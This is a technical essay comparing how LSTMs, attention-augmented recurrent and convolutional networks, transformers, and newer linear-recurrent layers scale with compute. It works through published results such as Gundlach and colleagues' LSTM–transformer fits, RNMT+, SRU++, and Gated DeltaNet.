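*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021), a paper from Amazon, was the first of these comparisons to fit separate compute curves to LSTMs and transformers. It used audio from 23,000 hours of English voice commands. The models processed the audio in slices of a hundredth of a second and, at each slice, predicted ten consecutive slices, starting with the current one. The middle of the model was either a stack of LSTM layers or a transformer, and everything else stayed the same.

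Droppo and Elibol trained LSTMs of one to six layers and transformers of two to eleven. From the widths they give, the largest LSTM stack had about 113 million parameters and the largest transformer stack about 65 million. They fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each level of compute. The scaling exponent was −0.167 for the LSTMs and −0.197 for the transformers. Halving the reducible loss would take 63.5 times the compute with LSTMs and 33.7 times with transformers. The LSTMs were better at small sizes, and the transformers became better only at larger ones.

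By the formula for unequal exponents, the compute multiple in this case grows as the LSTM's compute raised to the power 1 − 0.167/0.197, or about 0.15. If the LSTM's compute increases a thousandfold, the multiple becomes 2.9 times larger.

The same irreducible loss, 0.306, fit both the LSTM and the transformer. This is evidence against the claim that LSTMs plateau, because most of the losses were between about 0.32 and 0.35, close enough to 0.306 that a clearly higher minimum for LSTMs would probably have shown. However, the loss is an average error in audio features, and speech differs from text in how much depends on distant context, so the numbers themselves do not carry over to language models.

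### The comparison on web text

Gundlach and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for language. They trained one-layer LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of 1.6 to 29 million on C4, a large collection of web text. Both used the same tokens, read texts of 128 tokens and trained in batches of 128. Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs.

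The LSTM followed a strong recipe from 2017, but without the dropout it relied on. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to stop it memorizing a small data set. With so much web text, memorization was not a problem, and dropout only hurt performance. Removing it from an LSTM 64 units wide lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

Gundlach and colleagues compared this LSTM with two transformers. Their modern transformer has the refinements that became standard after 2017. Their "retro" transformer reverses four of these: the activation function, the normalization, the encoding of word order and the schedule for the learning rate. For each type of network, they found the lowest loss that any model reached at each level of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the points from 10¹⁶ operations upward:

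$$L = 1.9 + A\,C^{\alpha}$$

| Model | *A* | α | Fall in reducible loss when compute doubles | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 39.7 | −0.067 | 4.5% | 31,000 times |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | −0.089 | 6.0% | 2,400 times |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | −0.093 | 6.2% | 1,700 times |

*A* is the reducible loss that the curve would give for a single operation. No model trains with so little compute, so the transformers' larger values of *A* do not mean that they are worse. The LSTM's exponent is close to Hestness and colleagues' −0.0656 only by coincidence, because theirs relates total loss to data, not reducible loss to compute.

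The retro transformer has nearly the same exponent as the modern one, so the steeper slope seems to have come with the original transformer, and the later refinements mostly shifted the curve. According to the fits, the four refinements together gave only a 1.33-fold gain at a loss of 5.3.

### How the multiple grows

To see what the exponents imply, take a reducible loss *r* and work out the compute each network needs to reach it. For the LSTM this is (39.7/*r*) to the power 1/0.067, and for the modern transformer (86.2/*r*) to the power 1/0.093. The compute multiple is the ratio of the two:

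$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{transformer}}}=\frac{(39.7/r)^{1/0.067}}{(86.2/r)^{1/0.093}}=\text{constant}\times r^{-4.17}$$

The multiple becomes 18 times larger every time the reducible loss halves.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that an LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The multiple therefore grows 3.7-fold, close to the 3.6 given by the formula. Both estimates come from fitted lines and involve some extrapolation. At 3.4, both networks need less than 10¹⁶ operations, which is below the range of the fits, and the training curves give a multiple of 5.9. At 2.5, the fitted line puts the LSTM's requirement at about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, but the largest LSTM run used only about 10¹⁷, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The evidence that the multiple grows as loss falls is therefore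 stronger than the evidence for the value of 29.

As a function of the LSTM's compute, the multiple is

$$f(C)\approx 0.00024\,C^{0.28}$$

and every thousandfold increase in compute makes it 6.9 times larger. In speech, the same increase made it 2.9 times larger.

| LSTM's compute | LSTM's loss | Compute a modern transformer needs for the same loss | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 5.26 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
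| 10¹⁷ | 4.78 | 7.4 × 10¹⁵ | 14 |
| 10¹⁹ | 4.02 | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | 49 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.21 | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 365 |

The last row uses the compute that Gundlach and colleagues assign to notable models in 2023, which is about 100,000 times what their largest LSTM used.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a multiple of about 77 at 2017 compute and 352 at 2023 compute. The figure of 352 is for what they call a Kaplan transformer, a retro transformer whose developers follow the 2020 advice of Kaplan and colleagues to use most additional compute for a larger model and little of it for more text. Later work showed that this was wasteful. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the waste, a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute, from a published formula rather than by training such a model.

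These extrapolations seem to hold the transformer's compute fixed, which makes them easy to misread. According to the fits, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times the compute to match an efficiently trained retro transformer that used 1.3 × 10²² operations. Dividing by 3.7 gives about 380, close to the published 352 given the rounding in the printed coefficients. If the LSTM used 1.3 × 10²² operations instead, the multiple is only 234 for the retro transformer and 365 for the modern one. Going back six years to 2017, at 4.1-fold growth a year, gives about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. The multiple is then about 87 with the transformer's compute fixed, not far from the published 77, and about 29 with the LSTM's compute fixed.

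At the transformer's compute, the multiple is how many times more compute an LSTM would need to match the real models of 2023. In a world without the transformer, laboratories would spend the same compute as in the real world, but on LSTMs, so the multiple at the LSTM's compute applies. The two multiples differ by a factor of about six for the retro transformer in 2023, so the choice between them affects any conversion into years.

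The extrapolated figures have also changed between revisions of the paper. Gundlach and colleagues first released it in November 2025, and the figures here are from a later version that cites work from September 2026.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues provide a rough check from historical models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a statistical model to published results and estimated that the transformer's advantage over the other designs in their data was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues credit them with a factor of 60, which does not match the March 2024 version of the paper. The lower estimate does not rule out an advantage that grows with compute, because it is a single number for models of many sizes, and some of the other designs were newer than the LSTM.

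### Sensitivity to the exponents

The statistical error in the fits is at most 0.001 in either exponent. Errors in the design of the experiment could be much larger, so Gundlach and colleagues tested how a 25% wider or narrower gap between the exponents would change their estimate of all algorithmic progress up to 2023. That estimate is a factor of 3,360, which combines the factor of 352 with factors of 3.7 from better use of data and 2.6 from smaller improvements.

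If the LSTM's curve still passes through its fitted loss at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. Holding the coefficient *A* fixed instead gives a range of 17 to 2.16 million, which is too wide to be informative. With *A* fixed, the curve pivots at a compute of one operation, so a small change in slope also changes the losses it gives within the range of the experiments. At 10¹⁶ operations, the LSTM's reducible loss would rise from 3.4 to about 4.3 or fall to about 2.6, and the fitted data rule out errors of that size.

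The range from 485 to 35,860 is also for a fixed amount of transformer compute. If the LSTM's compute is instead fixed at 1.3 × 10²² operations, the same change in slope moves the multiple for a modern transformer from 365 to between about 140 and 980, still a sevenfold range. If the exponents were equal and the curves differed only in height, the multiple would stay near 14, its fitted value at 10¹⁷ operations.

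An error of 25% in the gap between the two exponents is quite possible. The gap is only 0.026, and the transformer exponents that Gundlach and colleagues cite from other studies range from 0.092 to 0.154 in absolute value, depending on the data and the tokenizer. Their comparison uses the same data and tokenizer for both networks, which removes much of this variation but not any error that affects only the LSTM.

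The value of the irreducible loss matters less. Gundlach and colleagues repeated the fits with values from 1.6 to 2.2 and found relatively little effect on the exponents. When they fitted the value as well, it was close to 1.9 for all three networks. This is mild evidence that the LSTM does not plateau early. But they allowed only values between 1.3 and 2.2, and the largest LSTMs had losses of about 4.8, so a plateau at 3.0 would have been hard to detect.

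### Whether the LSTM had a fair trial

Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each type of network in the same way. They tried eight learning rates at 11 widths, in short runs with 5% of the recommended number of tokens. They fitted a curve to the results to predict the best rate at each size. They also trained two-layer LSTMs, which did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size and had a shallower slope. These checks make it unlikely that a poor learning rate or the use of only one layer explains the whole gap.

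They concede that better tuning could still narrow the gap or even change the slope. They found very little literature on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers. Even one of the best-equipped laboratories gave advice on model size in 2020 that turned out to be wrong. Plain gradient descent seemed inherently worse than Adam for transformers until someone found settings that almost eliminated the difference. Without transformers, people would have put the same kind of effort into LSTMs, and the measured slope doesn't reflect that effort.

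The size of the models is a more serious problem than it first appears, because the largest LSTM is mostly an embedding table. It is 384 units wide and has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the table holds 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters. The table is also the output layer, so about 94% of the arithmetic goes into turning the network's output into predictions, and only 6% into the recurrent layer that processes the text. The largest transformer is 256 units wide, and its 16 layers hold more than half of its parameters.

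An LSTM layer grows with the square of its width, while the embedding table grows only in proportion to it, so the LSTM layers would make up a greater share of a larger model. A layer and the table would be equal in size at a width of about 6,300. These experiments don't show whether the slope would stay the same once recurrence took up most of the compute. It could well become steeper, since each increase in compute would then add more to the part of the network that carries context. Kaplan and colleagues had a related problem with transformers and left embeddings out of their parameter counts because including them obscured the trend.

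A single layer would also be an odd choice for a large model. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol to support it, but that paper's rule is roughly 256 units of width per layer, which implies one or two layers at a width of 384 and six at 1,536. Droppo and Elibol also put residual connections between their LSTM layers, as a laboratory in 2017 could have done. In the experiments on web text, the transformers grew from 2 layers to 16 while the LSTMs only became wider, so some of the difference in slope may come from depth.

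Text length affected the comparison in both directions. The LSTM carried its state through all 128 tokens, but Gundlach and colleagues followed the 2017 recipe and let training corrections reach back only 32. The LSTM therefore got no direct training signal for storing information that would be useful 100 tokens later, while the transformer learned from the full 128. On the other hand, Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs did worse than transformers on later tokens in 1,024-token texts, so texts longer than 128 tokens would probably have increased the transformer's lead.

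The LSTM in these experiments had no attention, so the multiple of 365 applies to the fixed-LSTM version of the imagined world. In the 2017-attention version, the multiple would be lower to the extent that adding attention to a recurrent network makes up for the LSTM's weaker predictions on later tokens.

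## Recurrent and convolutional networks with attention, tested against transformers

Between 2017 and 2021, several researchers added attention to recurrent and convolutional networks and compared them with transformers. The first comparisons were in translation, where attention covers the source sentence. Later ones were in language modelling, where it has to cover earlier parts of the same text. Attention should help an LSTM most on later tokens, where LSTMs are weakest.

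### Translation

Attention had already improved translation a great deal before the transformer. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Pham and Manning reported a gain of 5.0 BLEU over English–German systems without it. The transformer's further gain was smaller. Google's 2016 LSTM translator, which had attention, scored 38.95 BLEU from English to French and 24.67 from English to German. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) trained the large version of the transformer at Google, and it scored 40.73 and 27.94.

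That lead did not have to come from the network, because the transformer arrived together with a set of training techniques. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the LSTMs and added four techniques to them:

- Multi-head attention runs several look-ups at every step (here four), each with its own weights.
- Layer normalization rescales the numbers inside a layer so that they neither explode nor vanish.
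- Label smoothing trains the model to give the correct word a little less than full certainty.
- Synchronous training makes all GPUs finish their share of a batch before the program updates the parameters.

They called the result RNMT+. It has six LSTM layers that read the source sentence in both directions and eight that write the translation.

| Model | English–French BLEU | English–German BLEU | Parameters (millions) | Operations per sentence pair (billions) |
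|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional translator | 39.49 | 25.01 | 263 | 15.7 |
| Transformer, base | 39.43 | 27.26 | 93 | 6.2 |
| Transformer, large | 40.73 | 27.94 | 375 | 31.2 |
| RNMT+ | 41.00 | 28.49 | 379 | 28.1 |

All these models used the same data, vocabulary, software framework and scoring. RNMT+ and the large transformer also had nearly equal parameter counts and made nearly the same number of passes through the English–French data (8.5 and 8.3). RNMT+ therefore used about 8% less training compute and scored 0.27 BLEU higher. That difference is small, and each score comes from a single run, so it is safer to treat the result as a tie, which puts the compute multiple at about 1.

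RNMT+ used twice as much GPU time as the transformer on English–French, since both trained for 120 hours but RNMT+ had 32 GPUs and the transformer had 16. Chen and colleagues tuned each network separately, so the batches, learning-rate schedules and regularization also differed.

They then removed the techniques one at a time on the English–French task. RNMT+ fell to 40.33 BLEU without label smoothing, to 40.44 with a single look-up instead of four, and to 39.68 without synchronous training. Without layer normalization, training broke down for both networks. Three of the four techniques are older than the transformer, but multi-head attention comes from the transformer paper, so a strict reading of the 2017-attention version excludes it. With a single look-up, RNMT+ is still only 0.3 BLEU behind the large transformer.

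Chen and colleagues also swapped the halves of the two translators. A transformer that read the source, with LSTMs that wrote the translation, scored 41.12, while the opposite combination scored 39.92. The LSTMs did better at writing, which is relevant to language modelling because the half that writes is a language model with the source sentence as an extra input.

In *How Much Attention Do You Need?* (2018), Tobias Domhan gave recurrent and convolutional translation models other parts of the transformer, such as repeated attention to the source text and feed-forward blocks with residual connections, but no self-attention. These models scored very close to the transformer. He also found that self-attention mattered more for processing the source text than for producing the translation.

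However, translation is an easy test of memory. Sentences are short (Chen and colleagues assumed 50 tokens when they counted operations), and attention gives the decoder access to the source sentence, so the LSTM only has to retain the few dozen words it has already produced. A tie in translation is therefore weak evidence that an LSTM would match a transformer on the later tokens of long texts.

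### How attention goes into a recurrent language model

A language model has no source sentence, so attention has to be applied to the model's own earlier positions. Tao Lei's *When Attention Meets Fast Recurrence* (2021) starts from the simple recurrent unit (SRU), which multiplies each token's input by three matrices to compute a forget gate, an output gate and the new content for the memory. Lei replaced those three multiplications with attention and called the result SRU++.

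First, each layer shrinks the token's input *x*ₜ to a shorter query, for instance from 2,048 numbers to 512, and computes keys and values from the queries:

$$q_t = W_q x_t,\qquad k_s = W_k q_s,\qquad v_s = W_v q_s$$

Second, it looks back over the positions up to *t*, where *d* is the length of the query:

$$a_t=\sum_{s\le t} w_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad w_{ts}=\mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

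Third, it adds the result to the query, normalizes the sum and expands it into the three vectors that the recurrence needs:

$$(u^f_t,\;u^r_t,\;u^c_t)=W_o\,\mathrm{norm}(q_t+\alpha\,a_t)$$

Fourth, the recurrence runs as before:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(u^f_t + p_f\odot c_{t-1}+b_f)\\
r_t &= \sigma(u^r_t + p_r\odot c_{t-1}+b_r)\\
c_t &= f_t\odot c_{t-1}+(1-f_t)\odot u^c_t\\
h_t &= r_t\odot c_t+(1-r_t)\odot x_t
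\end{aligned}
$$

The vectors *p* and *b* and the number α are parameters. Lei initialized α to zero, so the layer starts out purely recurrent and uses attention only as training raises α. In "The dogs near the gate", the look-up at "gate" can fetch the vector stored at "dogs", and the forget gate then sets how much of that vector enters the memory. The first three steps do not use the memory *c*, so SRU++ trains in parallel, as the simple recurrent unit does.

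A layer without attention leaves out α*a*ₜ, so the number of attention layers is easy to vary. Their position also matters. SRU++ has no position vectors, so attention in the first layer has no information about word order, and it did much worse there than in any other layer. After one recurrent layer, the vectors carry that information. Attention worked best near the top of the stack, after lower layers had processed the nearby words.

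Stephen Merity's *Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019) had earlier used the reverse order inside a block, with an LSTM layer first, then attention over its stored outputs, then a feed-forward layer. Merity presented the model as alternative history, as what an LSTM researcher might have built if the transformer paper had never appeared. He built it on a single GPU in his apartment. He designed the attention to need little compute and memory. Only the query passes through a matrix, and the model never changes a vector after storing it, so it can keep 5,000 positions.

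### Results on Wikipedia text

Both tested their models on enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of a copy of Wikipedia. The models predict one character at a time, and lower figures are better.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Merity's LSTM, four layers, no attention | 51 | 1.330 |
| The same, attention in one layer | 52 | 1.076 |
| The same, attention in all four layers | 54 | 1.068 |
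| Lei's recurrent network, ten layers, no attention | about 42 | 1.190 |
| The same, attention in the last layer | 42 | 1.033 |
| The same, attention in every layer | 42 | 1.022 |
| Transformer-XL, 12 layers | 41 | 1.06 |

Transformer-XL is a transformer from 2019 that also attends to vectors stored from the previous stretch of text. In both experiments, a single attention layer produced nearly all of the gain, and more layers added little.

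Merity's table exaggerates the effect of attention, though, because he used the settings of the model with four attention layers for the one with none, without any tuning. Other researchers had trained plain LSTMs of 48 million parameters to 1.195, and the Mogrifier, an LSTM variant, to 1.146. One attention layer closes 88% of the gap to Transformer-XL when measured from 1.195, and 81% when measured from 1.146. Those shares fall to 68% and 56% against the Adaptive Transformer, also from 2019, which reached 1.02 with only 39 million parameters.

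Lei's comparison is more closely controlled, because he trained the recurrent network and Transformer-XL with the same batch size, context length, learning rate and number of updates. He took these settings from the transformer's recipe, which if anything favours the transformer. The recurrent network did worse than Transformer-XL without attention, but adding a single attention layer put it 0.03 bits ahead.

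At about 50 million parameters, attention seems to remove most of a plain LSTM's deficit relative to a transformer. The reduction is roughly half to nine-tenths on a fair reading of Merity's results, and the deficit disappears in Lei's recurrent design. Both kinds of model could look back over a few thousand characters, or several hundred words of English.

The pattern held in somewhat larger models. On WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million words from Wikipedia articles, SRU++ with 225 million parameters and attention in two of its ten layers reached a perplexity of 17.3. A standard transformer with 247 million had reached 18.7, and Transformer-XL with 257 million had reached 18.3. Two transformers with further additions, one of which searches a store of text for similar passages, did better than all of these, at 15.8.

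Lei also repeated a small German–English translation experiment four times for each network. The recurrent model averaged 36.3 BLEU and the transformer 35.9, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1.

### GPU time and compute in Lei's comparison

Lei reported that SRU++ needed 3 to 10 times less GPU time to train than leading transformers. The difference was larger on enwik8, where Transformer-XL took 356 GPU-hours and SRU++ with one attention layer took 22. These ratios measure GPU time, not compute. The two enwik8 models had almost the same number of parameters and processed the same amount of text, so their training compute was nearly equal by the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

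Most of the difference in training time came from how fast the programs ran. SRU++, unlike Transformer-XL, trained partly in reduced precision. Lei also measured a forward pass for SRU++ that was 4 to 5 times faster than in the published Transformer-XL program, which spent much of its time encoding word order. He noted that the Transformer-XL program could be improved.

On the billion-word benchmark, SRU++ probably did save operations, but by a smaller factor than it saved time. With 465 million parameters, it reached a perplexity of 23.5 in 63 GPU-days, while a transformer of the same size took three times as long, 192 GPU-days, to reach 23.9. SRU++ trained on 78 billion tokens (800,000 updates on batches of 98,000) and the transformer on about 128 billion (about a million updates on batches of 128,000), so the saving in operations was roughly 1.6-fold.

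A laboratory in the imagined world might not have had either model. Merity took his feed-forward layer from the transformer and his optimizer from 2019, but his LSTM is closer to the 2017-attention version, because both the LSTM and the look-up over its stored states existed by 2016. Lei combined the transformer paper's form of attention with the simple recurrent unit, so SRU++ belongs to the continued-research version.

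Both experiments also had the unavoidable benefit of hindsight. Merity believed that a result that needs a cluster one year needs only a home computer the next, because people usually find a more efficient way to do something once they know it is possible. Transformers had already shown what loss was possible on enwik8, so researchers without them would have had less reason to look for a better LSTM.

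### The reach of a convolutional stack

Convolutional networks were the other serious option in 2017. The language model of Dauphin and colleagues applied two convolutions to the same window and used one to gate the other:

$$h = (X * W + b)\odot\sigma(X * V + c)$$

Here *X* is the sequence of input vectors, the star stands for convolution, *W* and *V* are the weights of the two convolutions, and *b* and *c* are offsets. The model had no attention to extend its context beyond the range of its convolutions.

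With a window (the kernel) of *k* tokens, the first layer covers *k* tokens. Every further layer adds *k* − 1, so a stack of *n* layers covers

$$R = 1 + n(k-1)$$

tokens, including the current one. Reach therefore grows in proportion to depth and to window width. Jonas Gehring and colleagues published a convolutional translator a month before the transformer, in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017). In the English–German version that Chen and colleagues trained, each half had 13 layers with a window of three tokens and two layers with a window of one. Its reach was 1 + 13 × 2 = 27 tokens. The half that wrote the translation could thus use the 26 positions before the current one.

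An ordinary convolution has *k* × *d*² weights for a window of *k* tokens and vectors of length *d*, so wider windows need more weights. For 24 layers to cover 2,048 tokens, each would need a window of 87. With *d* = 1,024, that is 91 million weights per layer, compared with 3 million for a window of three. Spacing the positions further apart in higher layers avoids the extra weights, but each layer then skips most of the text between them.

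Attention removes the limit of a fixed window, and Gehring and colleagues used it in every layer of the decoder, the half of the network that writes the translation. Each decoder layer attended separately to the whole source sentence, but it could still access the translation written so far only through the stacked convolutional windows.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, this model did slightly better than Google's 2016 LSTM translator but used far more compute than the transformer. To reach about the same English–French score as the base transformer, it made 62.2 passes through the data instead of 20.7 and used 2.5 times as many operations per sentence pair, or about 7.6 times as much compute in total. On English–German, it made as many passes as the transformer and scored 2.25 BLEU lower.

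The comparison was not entirely fair. Chen and colleagues did not tune the model further for French because it converged so slowly, and they did not try to improve it as they had improved the LSTM. Domhan's result suggests that such work would have narrowed the gap.

*Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions* (2019), by Felix Wu and colleagues, introduced convolutions that need few weights even for wide windows. The lightweight version slides over each entry of the vectors separately, with groups of entries sharing the same weights, and leaves the mixing of entries to ordinary matrices. Even without sharing, a window of 87 would add only about 89,000 weights to a layer with *d* = 1,024. The dynamic version computes the window's weights at each token from that token alone. It resembles attention limited to a window, except that attention computes its weights by comparing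 the token with the others. Wu and colleagues found both versions competitive with transformers, mainly in translation.

Two years later, Yi Tay and colleagues trained such networks on large amounts of web text before adapting them to specific tasks. In *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?* (2021), they reported that convolutions matched or beat transformers on several tasks, but not on those that require comparing two passages, such as a question and a paragraph. Without self-attention, the network has no direct way to relate a word in one passage to a word in the other.

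### Whether attention changes the slope

All of these comparisons cover only one or a few model sizes. The plain LSTM's larger problem was its scaling exponent, so it matters more whether a recurrent or convolutional network with attention improves as quickly as a transformer as compute grows. Two studies from Google seem to have opposite results on this.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained ten kinds of network at up to five sizes each. They used the recipe of T5, a transformer that Google had trained to fill in gaps in web text. All models had the same data, tokens and number of updates. The ten included Wu's lightweight convolutions, with 17 million to 2.3 billion parameters, but no LSTM.

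The table's last column gives the compute multiple at the convolutional model's compute. It is interpolated between the transformer's sizes, assuming that training compute is proportional to the operations in one forward pass.

| Size | Loss, lightweight convolutions | Loss, transformer | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.10 | 2.02 | 1.3 |
| Base | 1.95 | 1.75 | 2.1 |
| Large | 1.76 | 1.61 | 3.8 |
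| XL | 1.75 | 1.49 | 6.8 |

At the smallest size, below those in the table, the two networks had nearly equal losses, 2.50 and 2.47. The multiple then grew steadily as compute per update increased about twentyfold. The gap was wider after the models were adapted to SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, with the XL transformer scoring 81.5 and the XL convolutional model 64.1.

Tay and colleagues summarize each network by the slope of its loss against the logarithm of compute, which they report as 0.54 for the transformer and 0.32 for lightweight convolutions. These slopes are not power-law exponents. A line through the transformer's five sizes also gives 0.54, in nats for every tenfold increase in compute, but the same calculation gives about 0.40 for the convolutions, so the published contrast may be somewhat too strong. The multiples in the table do not depend on either slope.

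In *Data scaling laws in NMT*, Bansal and colleagues compared a transformer translator with one that kept the transformer for reading the source but wrote the translation with LSTMs. Both had about 300 million parameters. They trained on 500,000 to 512 million pairs of sentences, and the loss followed

$$L(D)=\alpha\,(D^{-1}+C)^{p}$$

where *D* is the amount of data in millions of pairs. Here α sets the height of the curve, and *C* represents the limit that model size imposes. One exponent, *p* = 0.285, fitted both networks, while α was 1.969 for the transformer and 2.011 for the version with LSTMs. As long as data is the bottleneck, the loss falls as the power *p* of the data. The version with LSTMs then needs (2.011/1.969)^(1/0.285) = 1.08 times as much data, at every level of loss. On this evidence the choice of network affects only the constant.

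Both findings can be true, because networks with the same exponent for data can have different exponents for compute. The fitted values of *C* were 0.057 for the transformer and 0.078 for the version with LSTMs. With unlimited data, the transformer's loss would level off at 0.87 and the LSTM version's at 0.97. As the data increases from one million to 512 million sentence pairs, the gap between the fitted curves grows from 0.05 to 0.10, even though the exponent is the same. A laboratory would have to close the gap by adding parameters, which takes more compute.

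The networks also differed in how much attention they kept. Bansal and colleagues replaced only the translator's decoder, which according to Domhan needs self-attention less than the encoder does, and the new decoder could still attend to the source text. The lightweight convolutions had no self-attention. Tay and colleagues also tested the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had built from convolutions and attention. It had a slope of 0.44, and its compute multiple was only about 1.5 at the two largest sizes. It is derived from the transformer, but its results suggest that a convolutional network falls behind much less at scale if it keeps self-attention.

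Finally, scaling exponents are hard to measure. Bansal and colleagues estimated that random variation of 2% in the loss gives the measured exponent a standard deviation of 0.02. This is precise enough to rule out a data exponent 28% lower than the transformer's, but not one 5% lower. Gundlach and colleagues found a relative gap of 28% in the compute exponent.

The choice of formula adds to the uncertainty. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai showed in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) that exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 fitted one image-recognition curve almost equally well. The best fit was −0.24, but −0.40 predicted later results better. They also refitted the translation data. For the LSTM version, Bansal and colleagues' formula, fitted on up to 256 million pairs, missed the loss at 512 million by about 6%, while a more flexible one missed by about 1%.

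None of these studies fitted a compute curve to a recurrent language model with attention over its own earlier states, the network most relevant to the 2017-attention version. There is some reason to hope that its curve would be steeper than the plain LSTM's. If the plain LSTM improves slowly because it makes poor use of distant text, from which larger training runs gain more, attention addresses the cause directly. If the recurrent layers themselves cause the slow improvement, attention in one or two layers may lower the curve without making it steeper.

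The models were also small by later standards. Training the largest recurrent one with attention, Lei's 465-million-parameter model, took at most about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. Training GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10²³, or about 1,400 times as many. If the recurrent model matched the transformer exactly at Lei's compute but had a scaling exponent 10% lower, the compute multiple would grow from 1 to about 2 at GPT-3's compute. With the plain LSTM's 28% shortfall, it would grow to about 8.

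## Recent recurrent and hybrid models that rival transformers

Since 2023, researchers have trained recurrent language models on trillions of tokens, some with a few attention layers and some with none. The largest such model to be compared with a closely matched transformer used about three-quarters of GPT-3's training compute. In most comparisons of this kind, the recurrent model did as well as the transformer or slightly better, whereas plain LSTMs have done clearly worse than transformers on web text. Because the new recurrent layers differ greatly from an LSTM, these results bear mainly on the scenario in which architecture research continued without the transformer.

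### How the newer layers write and read

Unlike an LSTM, the newer layers compute their gates from the input alone and update their state linearly, which lets them train in parallel. The quasi-recurrent network had both features in 2016. Since then, the state has become a matrix instead of a list of numbers, and the latest layers replace old content differently.

For each token, the newer recurrent layers compute a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, as attention does. Attention stores every key and value separately, while these layers multiply the value by the key to get a matrix, *vk*ᵀ, and add it to a single state matrix *S*. They read from the state by multiplying *S* by *q*.

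Three of these layers look very similar in one notation. Tri Dao and Albert Gu introduced Mamba-2 in 2024. In the same year, Maximilian Beck, Korbinian Pöppel and colleagues introduced the xLSTM's matrix cell, and *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced Gated DeltaNet. Without their output gates and short convolutions, the updates are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Mamba-2:}\quad & S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+\beta_t v_t k_t^{T}, && o_t=S_t q_t\\
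\text{xLSTM:}\quad & S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+\beta_t v_t k_t^{T},\quad n_t=\alpha_t n_{t-1}+\beta_t k_t, && o_t=\frac{S_t q_t}{\max(|n_t\cdot q_t|,\,1)}\\
\text{Gated DeltaNet:}\quad & S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{T}\right)+\beta_t v_t k_t^{T}, && o_t=S_t q_t
\end{aligned}
$$

Here α sets how much of the old state stays, β sets how strongly the layer writes, *o* is the output and *I* is the identity matrix. In Mamba-2, one number computed from the token determines both α and β, so a stronger write also means more forgetting. In the xLSTM, β is an exponential and can be much larger than 1. The vector *n* adds up the weights of past writes, and dividing by it turns the read into a weighted average.

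Suppose a story has mentioned a red door and a green gate, and now someone paints the door green. Let the key (1, 0) stand for the door and (0, 1) for the gate, and let the value (1, 0) stand for red and (0, 1) for green. The state before the painting is

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

with the door's colour in the first column and the gate's in the second. The new token has the door's key and the value for green. With α = 0.9 and β = 1, the layers write

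$$
S_{\text{Mamba-2}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\1&0.9\end{pmatrix},\qquad
S_{\text{Gated DeltaNet}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0.9\end{pmatrix}
$$

A later query for the door's colour, (1, 0), returns the first column. This is (0.9, 1) in Mamba-2, almost as much red as green, and (0, 1) in Gated DeltaNet, which is green. In both models, the gate's colour is still green, with a value of 0.9.

The xLSTM's matrix is the same as Mamba-2's. If *n* was (1, 1) before the write, it is now (1.9, 0.9), and the read gives (0.9, 1) / 1.9 = (0.47, 0.53). The xLSTM has to write the new colour with a large β to make it dominate. With β = 20, the read is (0.04, 0.96).

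Gated DeltaNet can replace the old colour because of the delta rule, a learning rule from 1960. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) sets the rule out as a prediction, an error and a write, and Gated DeltaNet's update in that form is

$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+\beta_t\left(v_t-\alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t\right)k_t^{T}$$

The layer looks up what its faded state holds under the new key, here (0.9, 0), subtracts this from the new value, and writes only the difference, (−0.9, 1). This removes the old content without changing the gate's column, which a forget gate that applies to the whole matrix cannot do.

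The delta rule makes parallel training harder because each token multiplies the state by a matrix instead of a single number. But that matrix is just the identity minus the outer product of a vector with itself. This lets programs split the text into chunks and do most of the computation within each chunk as a few large matrix multiplications, which GPUs handle efficiently.

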